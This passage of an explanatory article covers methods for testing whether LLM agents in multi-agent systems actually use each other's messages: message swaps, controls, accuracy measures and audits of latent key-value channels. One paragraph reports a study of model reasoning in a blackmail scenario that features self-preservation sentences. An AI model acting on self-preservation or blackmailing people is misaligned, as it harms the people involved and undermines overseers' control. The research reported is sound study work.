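For these two question sets, the researchers also used a language model to predict whether the edited run would succeed, instead of regenerating the later steps. In a manual audit, these predictions had a precision of 90.9% and 86.2%, which may be good enough for finding likely repairs. But in a message swap, the experimenter wants to measure the receiver's response, so a prediction can't replace it.

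Feng and colleagues use a similar criterion. Their method replaces claims that several sources refute with corrections backed by evidence, then runs the system again. It can try different sets of claims until a run gives the right answer or the attempts run out, and it treats the successful set as the root cause. They repaired 65 of 141 failed runs this way. Requiring evidence rules out edits such as "Approve this refund", but the agent might have answered correctly on a second try without any correction.

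### When the original content returns

Replacing one message doesn't remove the original fact from the system. In the refund system with a follow-up question, the sender still has the 12-day receipt, so it repeats the old date whenever the receiver asks. The total effect of the swap correctly includes these answers, which can make it small even if the receiver relies entirely on what the sender tells it.

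Macar and colleagues measured how persistently ideas return in a model's own reasoning. They resample the trace from a chosen sentence onwards and find the most similar sentence in the new text. If the similarity is above a threshold, they resample again from that matching sentence. The original sentence's *resilience* is the number of rounds its content survives. In the blackmail scenario, self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds.

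The researchers then estimated each sentence's importance using only the continuations in which its content never returned. In this analysis, plans affected the decisions but self-preservation sentences hardly did. When the researchers didn't check whether content had returned, all the categories looked about equally important.

Keeping only the continuations in which the old idea doesn't reappear can bias the result, because the reasons it doesn't reappear may also affect the decision. In the refund example, the old date reappears only when the receiver asks for confirmation. If the receiver asks mainly about claims it is likely to grant, keeping only the runs without a question will exaggerate the effect of the new date.

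An experimenter can avoid this selection by correcting each later message that brings back the old date, then continuing the run. The number of corrections measures a message's resilience. A program that extracts the number of days from each message can detect the old date more reliably than embedding similarity can. Each correction is another intervention, so the result is the effect of keeping the date at 45 days throughout the conversation, which may differ from the effect of one wrong message.

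Changing the receipt that the sender reads is simpler and keeps the sender's later messages consistent. But the sender may then change other things, such as its recommendation, so this measures the effect of a different receipt.

The receiver's reply can also change what the sender writes next. Suppose the receiver refuses 96% of claims after reading "45 days". The sender appeals half of these refusals by mentioning that the customer is a regular, and the receiver grants 20% of the appeals. The final refund rate is 4% + 0.96 × 0.5 × 20% = 13.6%. The swap causes the appeals, but the extra refunds come from the new argument. Recording both the first and final answers separates the swapped message's effect on the first answer from the effect of the appeals.

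With more than two agents, such changes can spread further. Liu and Li note that replacing one agent's message changes the information available to all the others. They describe a method called C3, which fixes the history before one agent's decision, samples alternative messages from that agent and compares what follows.

### A receiver that can open the receipt

The receiver may also find the original fact without the sender's help. Suppose it can open the receipt with a tool. It does so in 20% of runs when the message gives 12 days, and in 95% when the message gives 45. If it opens the receipt, it follows the date there, granting 98% of refunds for 12 days and 2% for 45. Otherwise it relies on the message and grants 96% or 4%. These invented figures give the following refund rates:

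| | Receipt shows 12 days | Receipt shows 45 days | No access to the receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message gives 12 days | 96% | 77% | 96% |
| Message gives 45 days | 93% | 2% | 4% |
| **Effect of the message** | **3 points** | **75 points** | **92 points** |

For the original kettle claim, the swap lowers the refund rate by only 3 points, because the late date causes the receiver to open the receipt in most runs, and the receipt then leads to a refund. As in the example of Suzy and Billy, a second cause takes over when someone removes the first. An experiment with 100 runs per message would probably miss so small a drop, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the receiver ignores the sender's date.

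A null result therefore supports only the conclusion that, for this claim and with the receipt available, changing the date in the message has little effect on the decision. It doesn't show whether the receiver read the message or what it would do without the receipt. A receiver that always opened the receipt, or one that granted every refund, would also produce a null result.

The log of tool calls helps tell these cases apart. If the receiver opens the receipt much more often after the swap, the message has influenced its behaviour, although not the final decision. The experimenter can also block the tool and repeat the swap, but should run both messages with the tool blocked, since a receiver may refuse a claim simply because the receipt is missing.

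A swap that has no effect in one direction can also have an effect in the other. If the receipt shows 45 days and the experimenter changes the message from 45 days to 12, the refund rate rises from 2% to 77%, because this receiver seldom checks a recent date.

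## Scoring the result and ruling out other explanations

After many swaps, the experimenter has a list of predictions from the high-level model and a list of outcomes from the real system. The usual summary is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps on which the two agree. Geiger and colleagues define it as an average over all the interventions, weighted by how often the experimenter makes each one:

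accuracy = Σ_i P(i) × (1 if the system's answer under swap i matches the prediction, 0 if not).

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) points out that perfect agreement is unlikely for networks that learned a complex task. Researchers therefore use this share to measure partial success.

If the receiver samples its words, we can replace the 1 or 0 with the probability that its answer matches the prediction. In the refund example, the high-level model predicts a refund exactly when V is "yes".

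| Message | Refund rate | Prediction | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days, plain | 96% | Refund | 96% |
| 12 days, hedged | 78% | Refund | 78% |
| 45 days, plain | 4% | Refuse | 96% |
| 45 days, hedged | 10% | Refuse | 90% |

With equal weights, the accuracy is (96 + 78 + 96 + 90) / 4 = 90%. No model that predicts a single answer for each message can score higher, because this one already predicts the more common answer to each. A model that always predicts a refund scores 47%, and one that predicts a refund for plain messages and a refusal for hedged ones scores 53%.

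The weights affect the score. If only one message in five is hedged, the same model scores 93.6%. The choice of pairs matters even more. Geiger and colleagues note that if the base and the source are the same input, interchange intervention accuracy is just ordinary accuracy. Pairs of different inputs that share a value are almost as uninformative. Suppose 90% of claims are inside the refund window and the experimenter picks pairs at random. Both claims will have the same value in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs. A receiver that ignored the message and always followed the receipt would therefore agree with the high-level model on 82% of swaps. It would score zero on the swaps that should change the decision, so the experimenter should report the score on those swaps separately.

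### Comparing distributions

The second way to score a model is to have it predict probabilities and measure how far they are from the observed ones:

mean error = Σ_i P(i) × D(observed distribution under swap i, predicted distribution).

D is a distance between distributions. When there are two possible decisions, the simplest choice is the difference between the predicted and observed refund rates. A model whose only input is V has to predict the same rate for plain and hedged messages. If it uses the average, it predicts 87% for "yes" and 7% for "no". A second model also has a variable for the wording, so it predicts a separate rate for each of the four messages.

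| Message | Observed | V only | Error | V and wording | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days, plain | 96% | 87% | 9 points | 96% | 0 |
| 12 days, hedged | 78% | 87% | 9 points | 78% | 0 |
| 45 days, plain | 4% | 7% | 3 points | 4% | 0 |
| 45 days, hedged | 10% | 7% | 3 points | 10% | 0 |
| **Mean** | | | **6 points** | | **0** |

Both models are 90% accurate, because hedging never changes which decision is more likely. Accuracy alone therefore gives no reason to add the wording variable, even though customers inside the window lose 18 points when the wording is hedged.

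The second model has four probabilities fitted to four observed rates, so it would match any four numbers, and its zero error is not evidence that it is right. The experimenter has to test it on fresh runs. If the fitting and the test each use 100 runs per message, we would expect a mean error of about 3 points from chance alone, even if the model is exactly right. The model with only V would still have an error of about 6 points. The experimenter could test the second model more strictly by using new hedges.

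A similar gap appears in neural networks. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that reaches 100% interchange intervention accuracy while its training loss is still above zero. *CAuSE* (2025), a method for explaining classifiers, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the output distributions of two networks under the same intervention. This divergence is a poor fit for a high-level model that predicts refunds with certainty, because it becomes infinite if the receiver refuses even once, while the Jensen–Shannon distance stays finite.

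### Positive signalling and positive listening

Researchers who train artificial agents to invent their own signals need to know whether the agents use them. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish *positive signalling*, where an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, from *positive listening*, where the messages change how another agent behaves.

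Researchers trained pairs of agents to play simple games in which the payoffs changed every round and each agent could send a symbol before acting. The agents learned to signal their next action. In games with two actions per player, the score for how much a message revealed about its sender's action was 0.202. But the score was still 0.198 when the researchers replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it, so the signals had developed without the other agent using them. In 89% of the games with two actions, and in nearly all the games with eight, changing the message had practically no effect on the other agent.

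Lowe and colleagues traced the signals to the networks' design. Each agent used the same layers to choose its action and its message, so the two became related by accident. With separate networks for actions and messages, the score fell to 0.028.

In the refund system, a log in which messages always give the correct date shows signalling, but showing listening requires changing the message. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) warns that a receiver can ignore even very informative messages.

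Averaging over contexts can hide the effects of wording, and it can also hide whether one agent responds to another's messages. Suppose one agent always announces its action truthfully, and the other always chooses the best response. Over many random games, each announcement is followed by each response equally often, so the announcements appear to have no influence. Lowe and colleagues avoid this with the *causal influence of communication*, a measure that calculates the effect of changing the message in each game and then averages across games.

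### Controls

If the refund rate falls after a swap, the new date is only one possible reason. Five controls help to rule out others.

| Control | What the receiver reads | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Identical message | The original text, inserted with the same software | Chance variation and faults in the software |
| Same-value swap | A different text with the same value | An effect of new wording, or of replacing the text at all |
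| Message from another example | The sender's message about a different case | A benefit from having any normal message |
| Self-written message | A text that the receiver writes from its own information, with a similar amount of computation | A benefit from extra text or computation that needs no sender |
| No message | Nothing | A decision that would be the same without the message |

The same-value swap is the most direct check on the value map. In the invented example, replacing the plain 12-day message with the hedged one lowers the refund rate by 18 points, while changing the date lowers it by 92. If the two figures were close, V would explain very little.

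Removing the message is the easiest control to run, but its results are the hardest to interpret. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks often fail on unusual input, so removing a message can reduce performance even if it contained nothing useful. For example, a receiver that decides refund claims may refuse every claim when it gets no message because it has no information, and those refusals wouldn't show that it uses dates.

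*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* shows how much the choice of control can matter when testing the effect of text. In the tests on frozen histories, the researchers also replaced the partner's latest message with other texts. The table gives the reduction in switching compared with no message, in percentage points, so negative numbers mean more switching.

| Text shown to the agent | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
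|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's message | 12.94 | 4.40 | −0.43 | −0.75 |
| Agent's own text, presented as the partner's | 13.13 | 5.37 | −0.17 | 0.25 |
| Unrelated text | 7.39 | 4.82 | −0.63 | 2.42 |
| Unrelated text, presented as the partner's | −8.19 | −0.52 | −6.38 | −10.92 |

For Granite, the partner's message has almost no effect compared with no message, but reduces switching by about 10 points compared with unrelated text in the same format. For Qwen, the partner's message is 21 points better than the unrelated text, but no better than the agent's own text presented as the partner's. Qwen's result therefore depends on the message being relevant, but apparently not on content only the partner could have written.

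Labelling a message as the receiver's own also matters. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) studied debates between models and relabelled a peer's answer as the receiver's own earlier answer, without changing the text. This shifted the receiver towards that answer by 0.75 logits for Qwen, 1.09 for Llama and 1.30 for Gemma, which multiplies the odds by roughly 2 to 4. An experiment that compares the contents of two messages should therefore attribute both to the same sender.

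Other debate studies use filler or irrelevant text. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) repeats a neutral sentence about a moderator until the text has as many tokens as the argument it replaces. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) replaces the other agents' arguments with reasoning about different problems, but cautions that this reasoning may still pass on useful arithmetic or formatting. It also has agents revise their answers without seeing any peer's response. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) compares GPT-4o's reactions to a bare opinion, an assertion, generic text and plausible but wrong reasoning. These texts also differ in length and style, so the comparisons measure the effect of the whole presentation.

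Replacing a message with one from another example can understate the message's effect when many examples share a value. If 90% of refund claims are inside the window, a random message from the log will usually describe one too. With plain wording, replacing the 12-day message with random ones would give a refund rate of 0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 4 = 86.8%. The rate would fall by only about 9 points, although the receiver follows the date almost perfectly.

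### The latent-channel audit

The most complete set of controls comes from a study of messages that are not text. In some multi-agent systems, one model passes another its key-value cache, the internal record it builds while processing text. Developers of such systems have reported better performance and credited the content of these "latent" messages. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (July 2026), Zhang and Emu tested this explanation on one such system, LatentMAS, with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

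The researchers gave the receiver either the actual message, a message about another question from the same test, a message the receiver had generated itself with the same amount of computation, or no message. The messages about other questions were about as long as the actual one, and the researchers averaged the results of four of them per question. Everything else about the receiver stayed the same. They defined five measures, three of them adapted from Lowe and colleagues.

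| Measure | Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Positive signalling | The message and whether the sender's own answer was correct | Information in the message |
| Positive listening | Actual message against none | Change in the receiver's predictions |
| Causal influence of communication | Actual message against one about another question | Change in the receiver's predictions |
| Content-attributable gain | Actual message against one about another question | Difference in accuracy |
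| Self-substitution gap | Actual message against a self-generated one | Difference in accuracy |

The tests were GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics). The overall effect of a message on accuracy is the sum of two parts:

(actual − none) = (other question − none) + (actual − other question).

The last term is the content-attributable gain. The effects below are in percentage points.

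| Test and model | Questions | Runs per question | Overall effect | Effect of a message about another question | Content-attributable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | 100 | 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | 60 | 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | 80 | 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 40 | 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500, 4B | 60 | 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
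| MATH-500, 8B | 40 | 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

On GSM8K, the 4B model did about as well with the right message as with no message (an overall effect of −1.00 points), but the message's content still mattered. A message about another question lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and the content of the right message recovered 5.17 of them. Both 95% confidence intervals exclude zero.

On MATH-500, messages raised the 4B model's accuracy by 15 points, but more than half of this gain also appeared when the message was about a different problem. The interval for the remaining 6.67 points runs from 0.42 to 12.50, so the evidence that the message's content helped is weak. For the 8B model, the interval for the gain attributed to content includes zero.

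The self-substitution gap separately measures how much better a model does with the sender's message than with its own. On GSM8K, the 4B model did 2 points worse with the sender's message, but the interval includes zero, so there is no sign that it needed a second model. On MATH-500, the 8B model did 10 points better, with an interval from 2.5 to 20 points.

These samples are small. A gain of 15 points on MATH-500 means nine more correct answers out of 60, and the 8B model's gain of 10 points means four out of 40. Zhang and Emu had set ±1 point as the margin for a negligible effect, and none of the intervals they plot for the last two measures lies within it. So the audit can show that some effects exist, but not that any are absent.

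Changes in the receiver's predictions were also a poor guide to changes in accuracy. The researchers measured predictions mainly at the first token of the answer. In some MATH-500 runs, this token's distribution hardly changed but accuracy rose, while large changes on the other tests didn't always improve accuracy. A refund decision may likewise begin with "Thank" in every run, even if the decision itself changes.

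The audit included checks on its own software. Using the actual message as the "other" message had to produce a difference of exactly zero, and hiding the message from the receiver had to remove any difference between messages. Repeated runs with identical settings gave identical output.

### When the receiver needs the message

A message can seem useless because the receiver could have solved the problem alone. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tested the same system with larger samples, both on problems the receiver could solve alone and on problems where it needed the message. In one task, the sender saw four pairs of random seven-letter strings, and the receiver had to match one string to its partner. With the cache from a sender that had seen the relevant pairs, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache from a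 sender that had seen irrelevant pairs, it scored 23–25%, about chance.

When given another example's cache, the receiver scored only about 11%. About 64% of its answers matched the other example's answer, so it was reading the wrong message and following it. These matches are stronger evidence than the fall in accuracy, since a confused receiver would also make more mistakes but wouldn't consistently give the other example's answer.

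On ordinary questions, which the receiver could answer alone, the right cache was hardly better than another example's. Using five runs of 500 questions, Cheng and colleagues established that the difference was within 2.8 points on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge for three sizes of Qwen3, and on the medical test MedQA for the 8B model. They chose this margin because LatentMAS's developers had reported an average gain of 2.8%. On MedQA, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with another example's cache lowered it by only 0.4. An experimenter who tried only zeros could have wrongly concluded that the cache's content mattered.

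*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) used similar controls for models that write an answer by revising it repeatedly. On science questions with the evidence divided between two agents, accuracy was 72.6% without a message, 80.8% with the right message and 46.8% with a message from another question. The paper reports a content effect of 34 points, the difference between the last two figures. But the right message raised accuracy by only 8.2 points compared with no message, and the other 25.8 points arose because the wrong message lowered it.

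In another task, they changed a fact known only to the sender. The receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases, but gave the answer implied by the new fact in only 72.9%. Interchange intervention accuracy counts a case only when the receiver gives the answer predicted by the high-level model, because counting any change would overstate how well that model predicts the receiver.

### Swapping messages by value

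Marincat (2026), in *What You Can't See Is What You Learn*, comes closest to the complete method of assigning values and swapping messages, though again without text. Each of his "societies" is a chain of four copies of a small language model that pass each other pairs of vectors called packets. Together they solve problems such as applying up to three operations, described in words, to a starting number, in arithmetic that wraps around after 16. In one version, each copy can read only its own part of the problem, while in the other, every copy can read all of it.

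The high-level variable is the running value, the result of the operations so far. Marincat replaced packets with ones from other problems in two ways. A *same-value transplant* used a packet from a problem with the same running value at that point, so the answer should have stayed the same. A *counterfactual transplant* used a packet with a different value, from which the expected new answer could be calculated. He matched the packets only by value, ignoring the problems' starting numbers and wording. As a further control, he rewrote the text of the problem instead of replacing a packet.

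The table shows the best and worst of the six restricted-reading societies he tested, and the only full-reading society that succeeded. Ranges cover the three connections between the copies.

| Society | Problems tested | Same-value | Counterfactual | Rewritten text | Packet deleted or replaced by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted, best | 160 | 99–100% | 98–100% | 97–98% | at most 6% |
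| Restricted, worst | 96 | 96–100% | 74–90% | 73–82% | at most 7% |
| Full reading | 155 | 12–25% | 15–26% | 70–91% | at most 7% |

The last column shows that all three societies needed their packets. In the restricted societies, a packet from a different problem worked almost as well as the original if it had the same value, but in the society with full reading, it usually failed. A deletion test alone would not have revealed this difference. The society with full reading responded correctly when the text changed, so it could do the arithmetic, but its packets depended on more than the running value.

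The evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Marincat tested only problems that the society had answered correctly, which for the worst society were 96 of 180. He chose the six societies after seeing their performance, and only one of them met all his criteria for the transplants. The wider experiment also failed its preregistered test, with a median accuracy of 69.88% on the longest problems against a threshold of 70%. Only one society with full reading succeeded, so its packets may not be typical.

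### Using these designs with text

Most of these controls need little adaptation for text. An experimenter can take same-value and different-value messages from the sender's log, insert messages about other claims, and have the receiver write its own messages. The software checks and the division of the overall effect into two parts also apply to text.

Replacing a message with zeros or random numbers has no close equivalent in text. An empty message, a string of random words and a neutral filler sentence would each affect a receiver differently. Text also varies in length, while Marincat's packets were all the same size. A message taken from another claim may contradict the receipt. Marincat also trained the copies to read packets in one task, while a refund receiver is usually a general-purpose model that has learned to respond to tone, wording and much else.

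Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, intervened on text. They connected six GPT-3.5 agents in various networks and selected 500 exam questions that the system had answered correctly and 500 it had answered wrongly. For the questions answered correctly, they changed one agent's instructions so that it gave a wrong answer. For those answered wrongly, they put the right answer into one agent's prompt. An agent's score was 1 if the final answer switched between right and wrong, and 0 otherwise. They averaged these scores over the agents, giving less weight to agents with more connections.

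Errors spread most easily when every agent was connected to every other. In a simple chain, the effect of an error was up to 19% lower, but correct answers also spread less. The intervention sets whether an agent's answer is right or wrong and lets the agent write the message, so the wording stays natural. But the arguments and tone can change along with the answer, and the score can't separate the effects of these changes.

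The score also relies on one run before the change and one after, so it includes chance variation as part of the effect. A system that answers a question correctly in 80% of runs will get that question wrong in 20% of re-runs without any intervention. Shen and colleagues could measure this share by re-running the questions with unchanged instructions and then subtract it from the score.
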